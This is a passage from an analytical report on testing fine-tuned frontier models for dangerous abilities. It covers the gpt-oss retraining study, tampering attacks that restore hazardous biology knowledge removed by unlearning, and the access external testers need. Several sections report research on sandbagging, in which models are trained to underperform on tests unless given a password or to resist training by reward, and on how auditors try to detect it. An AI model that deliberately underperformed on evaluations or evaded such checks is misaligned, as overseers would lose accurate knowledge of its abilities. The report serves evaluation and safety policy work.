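For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which a contestant must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They trained on the easier and unclassified challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. Many solutions are online, so they blocked the websites that carried them.

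OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger protection. If the retrained model scored lower than o3, it was presumably below "High" too.

### Gains in biology but not in hacking

Training raised the biology scores substantially on many tests. The biggest gain was on long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model scored above the experts' approximate 20%. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, but scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It also did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had been trained on that task.

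SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more tests, covering dangerous pathogens, laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. The score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated computer networks without hints.

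Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to ending the refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and the browser found something useful only 4% of the time. In 74% of attempts, the retrained model didn't open the browser. It mostly failed through general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, so it isn't surprising that a few hundred more exercises didn't fix these weaknesses.

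They also tried to raise the hacking score with fewer resources, using methods that included training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Allowing more attempts would eventually raise the score, but they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

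These results give some support to developers who test closed models with the safeguards off but don't train them for dangerous tasks. If most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and adding a browser, a helpful-only model with good tools would have shown much of it. But the results come from one model, and the fine-tuning data had obvious gaps. The cybersecurity set was strong on code-breaking puzzles but had no examples of real, undiscovered security flaws. The tools were also simple, and other researchers have got better results by splitting a task among several copies of a model.

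The evidence on adding more biological knowledge is also mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's original training data, but the model did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. Wallace and colleagues thought this might mean that attackers couldn't gain much quickly by restoring such material. Yet they also list further training on the missing documents among the things that might have raised the scores.

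The hacking results are the most outdated, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show. The 2025 test can't show whether a model that can already manage a long task would gain more from specialised practice than gpt-oss did, or gain less because it has less left to learn.

### What METR's review added

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as carried out and one as partly addressed.

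An earlier version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in protocols, had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled the test, so OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors. ProtocolQA was especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests that METR considered.

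The review was narrow. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and says this didn't change its conclusions.

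METR's main remaining concern was which scores would put a model in the High category. When METR asked, OpenAI replied that it weighs test results together with threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see how far the training raised the scores, but not how close they came to the thresholds.

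OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model. Neither OpenAI nor METR examined attackers with more resources than the seven-figure budget allowed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could train those weights further, paying only for that last part of the work. A budget that counts only the attacker's own money is too low in that case.

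### Tests in 2026

Some outside testing of closed models has since become more thorough without following the gpt-oss method. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of the same OpenAI model, including one with neither refusals nor filters for biology. This goes further than SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, which still had its refusals, but it remains a safeguards-off test. SecureBio found Astra highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump.

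More testing would probably have been hard to fit in, because SecureBio got access on October 26 and OpenAI released the model 22 days later, on November 17. A fine-tuned test in that time would have required training data prepared in advance and someone with the access to run the training.

Research on smaller models addresses fine-tuning more directly. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that data filtering, used as a safeguard for AI models that work with proteins, reduced the targeted abilities with little harm to other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection. Testing such a model without fine-tuning it could make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

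### Changing the weights to predict jailbreaks

Fine-tuning a closed model for a test may be worthwhile even if nobody outside the company will ever touch its weights, because testers who only send prompts can miss jailbreaks that somebody invents later. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrow an idea from engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. They asked whether changing a model's internals could help testers anticipate attacks from prompts that nobody has tried yet.

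They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case hazardous biology. They saved the model at eight stages under each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model itself by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights (pruning) or altering its internal signals.

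The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
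| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Fine-tuning the representation-rerouting model brought back most of the knowledge, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A tester who attacked the model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, the researchers compared it with an AISI prompt attack that only those connected with AISI could see, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might get out of a similar model.

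Milder changes were better at showing which models were weak. Models that revealed more knowledge after pruning, or after fine-tuning on harmless text, also tended to reveal more in response to prompts, though the link was weaker for AISI's attack. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst that prompts could do to a model. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included attacks on the model itself, a useful but modest improvement.

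Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues from this kind of evidence that resistance to tampering should be a priority for closed models as well as open ones. However, all the models tested came from one small Llama model, and frontier models may behave differently. The researchers repeated the work with nine versions of that model that other people had trained, most of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. Results from attacks on the model itself did correlate well with those from a commercial multi-turn jailbreaking method.

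The first row of the table shows a further limit of these short attacks, which recovered knowledge already in the weights but taught the model almost nothing new. On the original model, where nobody had hidden anything, the best attack on the model itself added one point and the best prompt attack added five.

For a closed model whose weights are secure, the study therefore supports only a short, cheap round of fine-tuning to bring out whatever the developer has suppressed. Spending millions of dollars to add new skills, which a jailbreaker couldn't reach, makes sense only if an attacker might be able to do that training.

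### How the test can give the wrong answer

A low score on a fine-tuned test may mean that the model can't learn the task, or that the testers trained it badly, often because the data was poor. In the gpt-oss test, o3 wrote the errors that the model was trained to find. If o3 tends to make a few recognisable kinds of mistake, the model could learn to spot those and still miss the ones that ruin real experiments. People with laboratory experience would write better examples, but they are expensive and slow. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was fairly small.

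The score can also be too high if the training data includes answers to the test or the model can look them up. Other testers could reasonably adopt OpenAI's precautions. Its researchers blocked websites with solutions, and they didn't report the retrained model's scores on the high school and college challenges because it had trained on them.

The training method can fail even when the data is good. One of the unlearning methods in the Llama study was designed to resist tampering, and only one of nine fine-tuning attempts raised that model's score by more than ten points. A team that tried only two or three set-ups would probably have called the model robust. Updating all the weights and using LoRA, which updates only a small added set and takes less compute, also worked to different degrees on different models. The researchers took the better of the two results each time, and testers of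 a frontier model should do the same.

Testers can first check their method on a model with a known, deliberately hidden ability. If fine-tuning doesn't recover that ability, a low score on the real model means little. Che and colleagues have published 64 of their models, which testers could use for this check, though success on a small Llama wouldn't guarantee success on a model many times its size. Sandbagging is a smaller worry here because, according to *When can we trust model evaluations?*, it is quite hard for a model to keep up when trained directly on the task.

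Changing a model can also damage it. The tamper-resistant version of Llama scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original, and often struggled to write fluently. The defence caused that damage, but clumsy fine-tuning can do the same. A model that can no longer reason will fail a weapons test for reasons unrelated to safety, and a more careful attacker would have avoided the damage.

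The remedy is to test general ability before and after training. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for attacking models in this way, measures how far a model complies with harmful requests and how well it still does on general knowledge and reasoning. It also helps to test the model repeatedly during training and keep the best copy instead of the last. In the gpt-oss test, the researchers set aside a group of hacking challenges to decide when to stop training.

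Comparisons with other models are easy to get wrong. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open-weight models in its comparison, so it underestimated what attackers could do with the other models. It partly made up for this by testing a commercial research tool that appeared to be DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. For OpenAI's purpose, the error was on the safe side because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it really was.

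For a closed model, the same shortcut could exaggerate what a thief would gain. Suppose a closed model scores 85 after training and the best open-weight model scores 70 without any. Theft appears to add 15 points, but if the open-weight model would reach 82 with the same training, theft adds only 3. Leaving both models untrained can understate the gain. Both might score 68 as released, but training might add 17 points to the closed model and only 5 to the open-weight one. Wallace and colleagues said they couldn't afford to retrain every model in their comparison, but retraining only the strongest rival, on the same budget, would remove most of the problem.

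Some score differences are too small to be meaningful. OpenAI's newest troubleshooting test had 52 questions, so each was worth almost two percentage points, and the margin of error on some of the hacking tests was several points wide. The retrained model's one-point lead over o3 in practical know-how could easily be due to chance. If a score is that close to the danger threshold, testers should add questions or repeat the training before anyone relies on the score being above or below it.

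## Weighing the three grounds and deciding which tests to run

A developer decides whether to sell fine-tuning or publish the weights, but someone could try to steal any closed model. Customers mostly can't fine-tune the strongest closed models of late 2026, so the case for testing fine-tuned versions of them depends mainly on the risk of theft.

The test is worth running only if the result could change one of the developer's decisions, such as how strictly to guard the weights, what to sell or whether to publish the model. If every plausible score would lead to the same action, the developer should spend the money on something else.

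### When a result can change a decision

Anthropic's 2023 policy let testers start with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to a more thorough one only if the model did well. A safeguards-off test can be a similar early stage. If the model already scores above a threshold without its safeguards, the developer has to apply the stronger protections regardless of what fine-tuning would add, so more training matters only for the next threshold.

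Claude Mythos 5 was in this position. Anthropic already treated it as able to help people make known weapons, so fine-tuning it on those tasks wouldn't have changed its protections. Testing a fine-tuned version could have helped only with the closer judgement about new weapons.

A smaller model can be a better candidate for fine-tuning than the strongest one. In February 2026, Anthropic reported scores on long virology tasks, with 0.8 as the threshold for stronger protections. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model under the lighter protections, scored 0.76 on one task, counting the best of five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 already had the stronger protections, so for that threshold Anthropic would have learned more from fine-tuning Haiku 4.5. Training a small model also costs less. The case isn't overwhelming, because the score reported for the lightly protected models on a second task was only 0.635.

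Developers can also skip the test and assume the worst. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise. After Claude Opus 4, it required the stronger protections for every model with similar or greater general abilities. This approach makes sense when the protections already exist and cost little to extend to another model. The approach is harder when the next level of protection is expensive or undefined. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic hadn't yet said what protections its next weapons threshold would require.

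### Which score to use for which decision

Suppose a model must score below 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and it scores 5 as deployed, 52 with its safeguards off and 63 after fine-tuning. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.

| Decision | Score to use | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | 5, or 52 if a jailbreak works perfectly | Keep it open |
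| Unfiltered access for vetted customers | Up to 52 | Allow it, but watch the 8-point gap |
| Fine-tuning service | A new score from testing the service itself; 63 until then | Keep it closed until testers have attacked it |
| Security of the weights | 63 | Strengthen it |
| Open release | 63 | Keep the weights private |

The safety case for the chat service is strong because even a perfect jailbreak would leave the model scoring below 60. If the safeguards-off score were 66, the decision would depend entirely on the filters and refusals, and testers would have to attack them much harder. Closing the chat service because of the fine-tuned score of 63 would be a mistake, since chat customers can't train the model.

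None of the three scores describes a fine-tuning service, because none of them reflects how well the provider screens customers' training.

For weight theft, the developer also needs to know which attacker's budget produced the 63. Suppose a criminal group's budget gets the model to 57 and only a state's budget gets it to 63. Better protection against criminals then wouldn't address this risk, because only states could push the model over the threshold. Even if the developer can't stop states, it at least knows which risk remains.

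An open release needs a wider gap than the other decisions because the developer can't reverse it. If the fine-tuned score had been 57, the developer could reasonably keep its existing security and test again in a few months. Publishing the weights at 57 would be much riskier because better training methods could later add three points, and the model would still be in circulation.

Without the fine-tuned test, the developer would have seen 52, concluded that the model was below the threshold and left its security unchanged. So if the developer plans no fine-tuning service or release, the test's only benefit is the better security that results from it.

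### How large a catastrophe would justify the cost

We can roughly calculate what would have to be true for the test to pay for itself, again using invented numbers. The test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of changing a security decision. Without that change, there is a 5% chance that someone would steal the weights, and a 1% chance that such a theft would lead to a catastrophe that the change would have prevented.

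Multiplying the three chances gives 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Dividing $2 million by that gives $20 billion, so the test is worth running if the catastrophe would cost more than $20 billion. If the third chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, that threshold rises to $200 billion.

Either figure is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Anthropic's February report cites a United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost nearly $8.5 trillion in lost global output over 2020 and 2021. For a catastrophe of that size, the test would be worth its cost even if the last probability were about one in 42,000.

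Halving any of the three chances doubles the break-even figure, but the last one, the 1%, matters most because it is by far the least certain. A developer can estimate the cost of the test fairly well, and can estimate the 20% from how close the model is to the threshold and how much similar models gained from training. The chance of theft is much harder to estimate, but 5% can be too low by a factor of twenty at most. The 1% could easily be a hundred times too high, and there is no record of similar catastrophes to check it against.

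That 1% also combines several guesses. Someone with the stolen model has to try to make a weapon, overcome the practical obstacles, and then use the weapon or let it escape. They must also be someone who would have failed without the model, and the stronger security must be good enough to have stopped the theft. If each of these five chances is 40%, the combined chance is about 1%. If each is 25%, it is about 0.1%. The result changes tenfold, even though few experts could defend choosing 40% over 25% for any single guess.

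Anthropic gives three reasons why it can't easily turn test scores into estimates of risk. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters. And the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Testing a fine-tuned model would reduce none of these uncertainties, although it would give a better idea of what the model can do.

A developer deciding whether a particular test is worth $2 million should take open-weight models into account, because a thief who could download an equally useful model would gain almost nothing by stealing the developer's. When deciding how well to protect its model, though, the developer should ignore other companies' models, since otherwise every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Anthropic refused to count them when it set its own risk levels in 2023, because it wanted to avoid a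 "race to the bottom".

The sum leaves out the cost of acting on the result. If the extra security costs $50 million, a 20% chance of having to buy it adds $10 million to the expected cost. This raises the total to $12 million and the break-even figure to $120 billion. For a catastrophe as costly as COVID-19 was forecast to be, the last chance would still only have to exceed about one in 7,000. For a cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage, the test wouldn't be worth its cost even if that chance were 1%.

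So a developer with money for only one fine-tuned test should probably spend it on biology. The gpt-oss results also support this choice, since training raised that model's biology scores far more than its hacking scores. A developer might still decide against the test if it counted only its own losses, because most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people.

### Leaving a safety margin instead

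An option that takes less work is to require stronger protection at a score below the danger mark, so that a model scoring under that line would stay below the danger mark even if someone fine-tuned it. In the invented example, a margin of 15 points would put the line at 45 and catch the model at 52 without any fine-tuning, but a margin of 5 points would put the line at 55 and miss it. To choose the margin, the developer needs to know roughly how much fine-tuning raises scores, which it can learn only by fine-tuning some models.

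In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability if training methods stayed the same. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should raise the alarm at 100. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model that just passed at 99 would be tested again at 396, still below 600.

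Anthropic designed this margin mainly to keep models that were still growing from crossing a threshold between tests. The threshold already allowed for fine-tuning by a thief, up to the 1% limit. If testers did less fine-tuning than that, they were using up a margin meant mainly for growth between tests.

A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions" of the margin's size, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper predictions later. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so the margin had to cover these gaps as well.

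The headroom in the 2025 policy was meant to cover fine-tuning products and theft directly, but Anthropic didn't quantify it. The policy required a full new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could also limit its further training. That would keep Anthropic from training the model past the threshold, but it wouldn't stop someone who stole the model from doing so.

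Margins would work better if developers fine-tuned at least one model in each generation and used the resulting gain to set the margin for similar models. They would need separate margins for biology and hacking, because gpt-oss responded so differently to training in the two. A wide margin also produces false alarms. With the line at 45, a model that scores 47 and could reach at most 49 after fine-tuning gets expensive security it doesn't need. Paying for that security may still cost less than fine-tuning every model.

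### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is a reason to fine-tune a model even if nobody will ever steal it. If a model deliberately did badly on a test, the safeguards-off score would be too low, and every decision based on that score could be wrong, including decisions about the chat service.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment, a contest that AISI ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, training two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though some were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

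The second team first spent 160 hours of work on the five models without being allowed to train them. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal signals. It judged only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. It then got another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. For each test, it took a single correct answer from a stronger model and repeatedly trained the model being tested on that answer.

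This training exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, raising its scores above the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test where the other sandbagger underperformed, but later analysis showed that it would have raised that score by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging.

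Fine-tuning was worse at distinguishing sandbaggers from honest models. One honest model gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it. The team got two of its five judgements right.

Two failed methods matter just as much to testers of closed models. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing, refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities didn't appear and most scores went down. So a helpful-only model can still sandbag, and a test with safeguards off may not reveal it. The basic fine-tuning that Anthropic's 2025 policy required might not have revealed it either. The second method, training on a different task from the one being tested, helped with the model that underperformed widely, but not with the one that underperformed only on the hacking test.

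Testers may therefore need correct answers to the dangerous task itself, which can be hard to get and risky to keep. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that might avoid this by setting a few of a model's internal signals to the values they have when it answers honestly. In eleven models that researchers had locked with passwords, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. When the researchers set it up with school science questions, it also brought out hazardous knowledge the model had withheld. But the right adjustment depended on how the model had come to sandbag, which a tester wouldn't normally know.

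The kind of fine-tuning matters too. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to resist training by reward could do so, but training on example answers quickly restored their abilities.

All this evidence comes from models that researchers made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. Both of their final sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and their tests had clear right answers, unlike many real weapons tasks.

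There is little sign so far that leading models sandbag on their own. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found no cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and look for refusals, deliberate mistakes or reasoning about either. Such a check would catch clumsy sandbagging, but in the AISI contest the investigators found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of the better-disguised sandbagger.

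Anthropic had a stronger argument for mathematics and software. It had trained Opus 4.6 to do well on tasks like those in the tests, so the model was unlikely to be able to sandbag on them. The argument is harder to apply to weapons tasks, because a developer has little reason to train a commercial model to be good at them.

A short round of training on the dangerous task is a cheap and sensible precaution at this level of risk. Suppose it costs $20,000 and has only a 2% chance of changing a decision. Using the earlier inputs for theft, it is worth paying for if the catastrophe would cost more than $2 billion, a tenth of the threshold for the full test. This estimate excludes the benefit to the chat service, where a hidden ability could matter without any theft.

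If training on one example raised the invented model's score from 52 to 61, testers might not be able to tell whether the model had been hiding the ability or had just learned it. The difference doesn't matter for the security of the weights, because a thief could train the model in the same way. For the chat service, the developer should assume that the model always had the ability and that a jailbreak might bring it out. A perfect jailbreak then no longer looks harmless, so the developer needs to test the filters much more thoroughly.

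### Errors to look for in a published report

Readers of a safety report can check whether each score supports the claim it is cited for. One common mistake is to assume that someone has stolen the model and still count its refusals as protection. A report makes this mistake if it cites a refusal rate in its discussion of theft. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated theft and refusals separately.

The word "fine-tuned" can also mislead, because sometimes it means only that the developer trained the model to refuse less or to use tools. Readers should treat the result as a safeguards-off score unless the report says that someone trained the model on the dangerous task, and with roughly what data and computing power.

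It is worth checking which model produced a score. Anthropic's February report lists the result of a trial on planning a biological weapon in the column for Claude Opus 4.6, but the trial used the older Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says so in a note, and the substitution mattered little because Opus 4.6 already had the stronger protections. It would be serious if a developer used an older model's score to show that a newer one was below a threshold.

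Readers should be suspicious of a "comfortable margin" when the developer doesn't say how much fine-tuning has added to similar models. A developer that says fine-tuning couldn't matter because the model already has strong protections still has to show that training wouldn't take the model over the next threshold.

Finally, an as-deployed score applies only where the safeguards run. It wouldn't have applied to Anthropic's contractors, who worked for months without the biological filters. The Next Web reports that they generated around 133 million exchanges, and that many of the vendors employing them couldn't have screened out even someone seeking a known weapon. In the invented example, those contractors would have been using a model that could score up to 52, while the developer reported a score of 5 for the chat service.

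## What access external testers need under each assumption

A reader can check whether a safety report uses the right score for each claim, but only someone with access to the model can check the score itself. An external tester who can only send prompts can repeat a safeguards-off test if the developer supplies a helpful-only version. To find out what a thief would gain by fine-tuning the model, the tester needs to be able to fine-tune it.

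The table shows what a tester needs under each assumption about attackers.

| Assumption | Model version | Training rights | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only send prompts | The release version with its safeguards on, and a helpful-only version with the filters off | None | At least 20 working days | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its list of safeguards and how well the filters perform |
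| Customers can fine-tune | The version that customers will train | The same as a customer's, through an ordinary account with all screening on | At least 20 working days, and more whenever the service changes | Every kind of training on sale, including through partners and to invited customers |
| Someone steals the weights | The current weights and a helpful-only version, both without filters | Unscreened training on examples and by reward, up to the assumed attacker's budget, and freedom to alter internal signals | Probably two to three months, or less if the training data is ready | Topics the developer filtered out of the training data, its own best scores and the danger threshold |
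| The developer publishes the weights later | The exact weights it will publish, including the raw model if that is part of the release | The same as for theft | The same, ending before the developer commits to a date | The same, plus the scores of the best open-weight models after similar training |

Two to three months is an estimate. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about 16 working days before its release, and spent them on tests that needed no training. Testing a fine-tuned model also requires collecting data, training the model at least twice in case the first attempt fails, and checking that the training didn't damage it.

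Testers need a training budget that matches the assumed attacker's, which an access agreement may not provide even if it lets them train the model. The developer would usually have to supply the computing power, since few testers could afford it. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and a single $10 million training run would use about a seventh of that.

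The tester needs to know which topics the developer filtered out of the training data, because a thief may try to train the model on the missing material. If the developer removed virology papers, for example, the tester should try training the model on them.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model a tester can reach. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access provides all the internal signals and the gradients, which are the numbers used in training to work out how to adjust each weight.

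Black-box access can include more than customers get, such as a helpful-only version of the model and a switch for turning off the filters. Testers can therefore run a complete safeguards-off test with black-box access alone.

Unfiltered fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on their own unscreened data, counts as grey-box access. Writing a new loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an answer is during training, counts as white-box access. The boundary is slightly unclear because the paper's short definition of white-box access also mentions fine-tuning in general.

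Charnock and colleagues then combine model access with information and time to make three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Extra information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, copies saved during training, written reasoning and optional filters | Broad topics in the training data, the standing instructions, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
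| AL2 | AL1 plus unfiltered fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | The model's tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 working days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus all internal signals and gradients, custom loss functions and direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Models with a step change in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

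Word probabilities can save a tester a lot of time. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, a tester with black-box access has to ask the question many times to estimate that rate. A tester who can see the probabilities can read the rate from them after asking once.

A test that assumes the weights have been stolen needs access somewhere between AL2 and AL3. AL2 lets the tester train the model but not alter its internal signals, which anyone holding the weights could do. It also doesn't specify how much training the tester can do or whether that includes reinforcement learning. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI allowing training on example answers in 2023 as a precedent for AL2. A tester limited to that kind of training couldn't repeat OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss, which relied on reinforcement learning.

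### Fine-tuning rights for models that users can't modify

In a footnote, Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning access "especially valuable" for models that users can modify. Their examples are open-weight models and GPT-4o, which Microsoft's customers could fine-tune. They also cite AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside evaluations, which recommends giving testers fine-tuning access if users can fine-tune the model.

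This is right about users, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the model. If developers followed the footnote as a rule, they could refuse testers permission to fine-tune nearly all the strongest closed models of late 2026, since customers mostly can't fine-tune those. These are also the models most worth stealing. Testers can also use fine-tuning to bring out knowledge that the developer has suppressed and to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. The footnote mentions neither use, and neither depends on who can modify the model.

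The rest of the paper makes a stronger case for fine-tuning access to closed models than the footnote does. It suggests AL2, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning, for any release with a significant jump in ability, whether or not users can fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 today, and they list extra access at AL3 as a way to reduce the risk of missing sandbagging.

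The AEF-1 recommendation is more of a problem because a developer could meet it without ever letting an outsider train a closed model. It would be better to base access on who could end up training the model, including thieves, and whether the result could change how the developer protects it. A tester should then be able to do a short, cheap round of training on any model near a dangerous threshold. They would need a budget of millions only when a thief's gain from heavy training could change the security decision.

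### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give external testers "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that a company could use state-of-the-art methods and still not comply.

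Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to give outside testers the model versions with the fewest safeguards when monitoring models after release, and so probably for the main tests before release too. That supports testing with safeguards off. The argument for fine-tuning rights is less direct. The Code expects testers to find out how well safeguards hold up against attack, and Charnock and colleagues infer that this may require training the model.

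The Code is more specific about time and sets a minimum of 20 working days for most tests. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed. Permission to train the model would be of little use to testers on that schedule.

During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so a tester could spend a month training a copy that no longer matches the version on sale. The developer can reduce this problem by letting the tester repeat a small part of the training on the final version and check that the gain is about the same.

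### The developer trains the model and an outsider tests it

In the simplest arrangement, the developer does all the training. The developer and tester agree on an attacker to simulate and a budget. The developer then collects data, trains a copy of the model and gives the tester access to it through a private interface. The tester asks the copy questions that the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI's work with SecureBio on gpt-oss broadly followed this arrangement.

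The tester can verify how well the trained copy does on the test questions, but not how hard the developer tried to train it. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to accept a low score. METR's review of gpt-oss partly addressed this problem by examining the method and asking for better training data.

Testers can ask for more evidence without doing any training themselves. The developer could show them samples of the training data, the scores at each stage and the runs it abandoned. Testers could also name a harmless skill that the model lacks and ask the developer to teach it to the model with the same software. If the model doesn't learn the harmless skill, testers have little reason to trust a low score on the dangerous one.

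Having the developer fine-tune the model for the tester takes less work than the alternatives, because the developer's engineers already know the model and the training software, and the tester needs only black-box access to the fine-tuned model. It's a reasonable minimum for a developer that makes any claim about theft.

### The tester sends data to the developer's servers

The developer can instead run a private version of a fine-tuning service with the screening turned off. The tester uploads example answers, or questions and a grader, and the developer's machines train a copy of the model. The tester questions that copy, changes the data and tries again. When the test ends, the developer deletes the trained copies. The weights stay on the developer's servers throughout.

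Testers who choose their own training data can catch a developer that fine-tuned its model badly. In the previous section's invented example, a model would be dangerous at a score of 60 and scored 63 after fine-tuning. Suppose the developer had used poor data and reported 57. If an outsider with a tenth of the budget reached 61, that would show the developer's score was too low. If the outsider reached only 55, that would prove much less, because the outsider had less money and knew less about the model.

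The tester still has to trust that the developer supplied the right model and trained it as instructed. The tester can partly check this after the release by sending the public version some of the prompts that the untrained copy answered and comparing the results. If they differ, the tester could ask for an explanation, though a difference wouldn't prove bad faith, since the developer may have updated the model or its filters.

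The developer has to build and maintain an interface for training its strongest model, which is extra work if it doesn't sell fine-tuning. The tester loses some secrecy, because the training data and the questions pass through the developer's machines. The developer could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test less useful. A contract can forbid this, but the tester should also hold back some questions for the next model.

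### The tester works on the developer's premises

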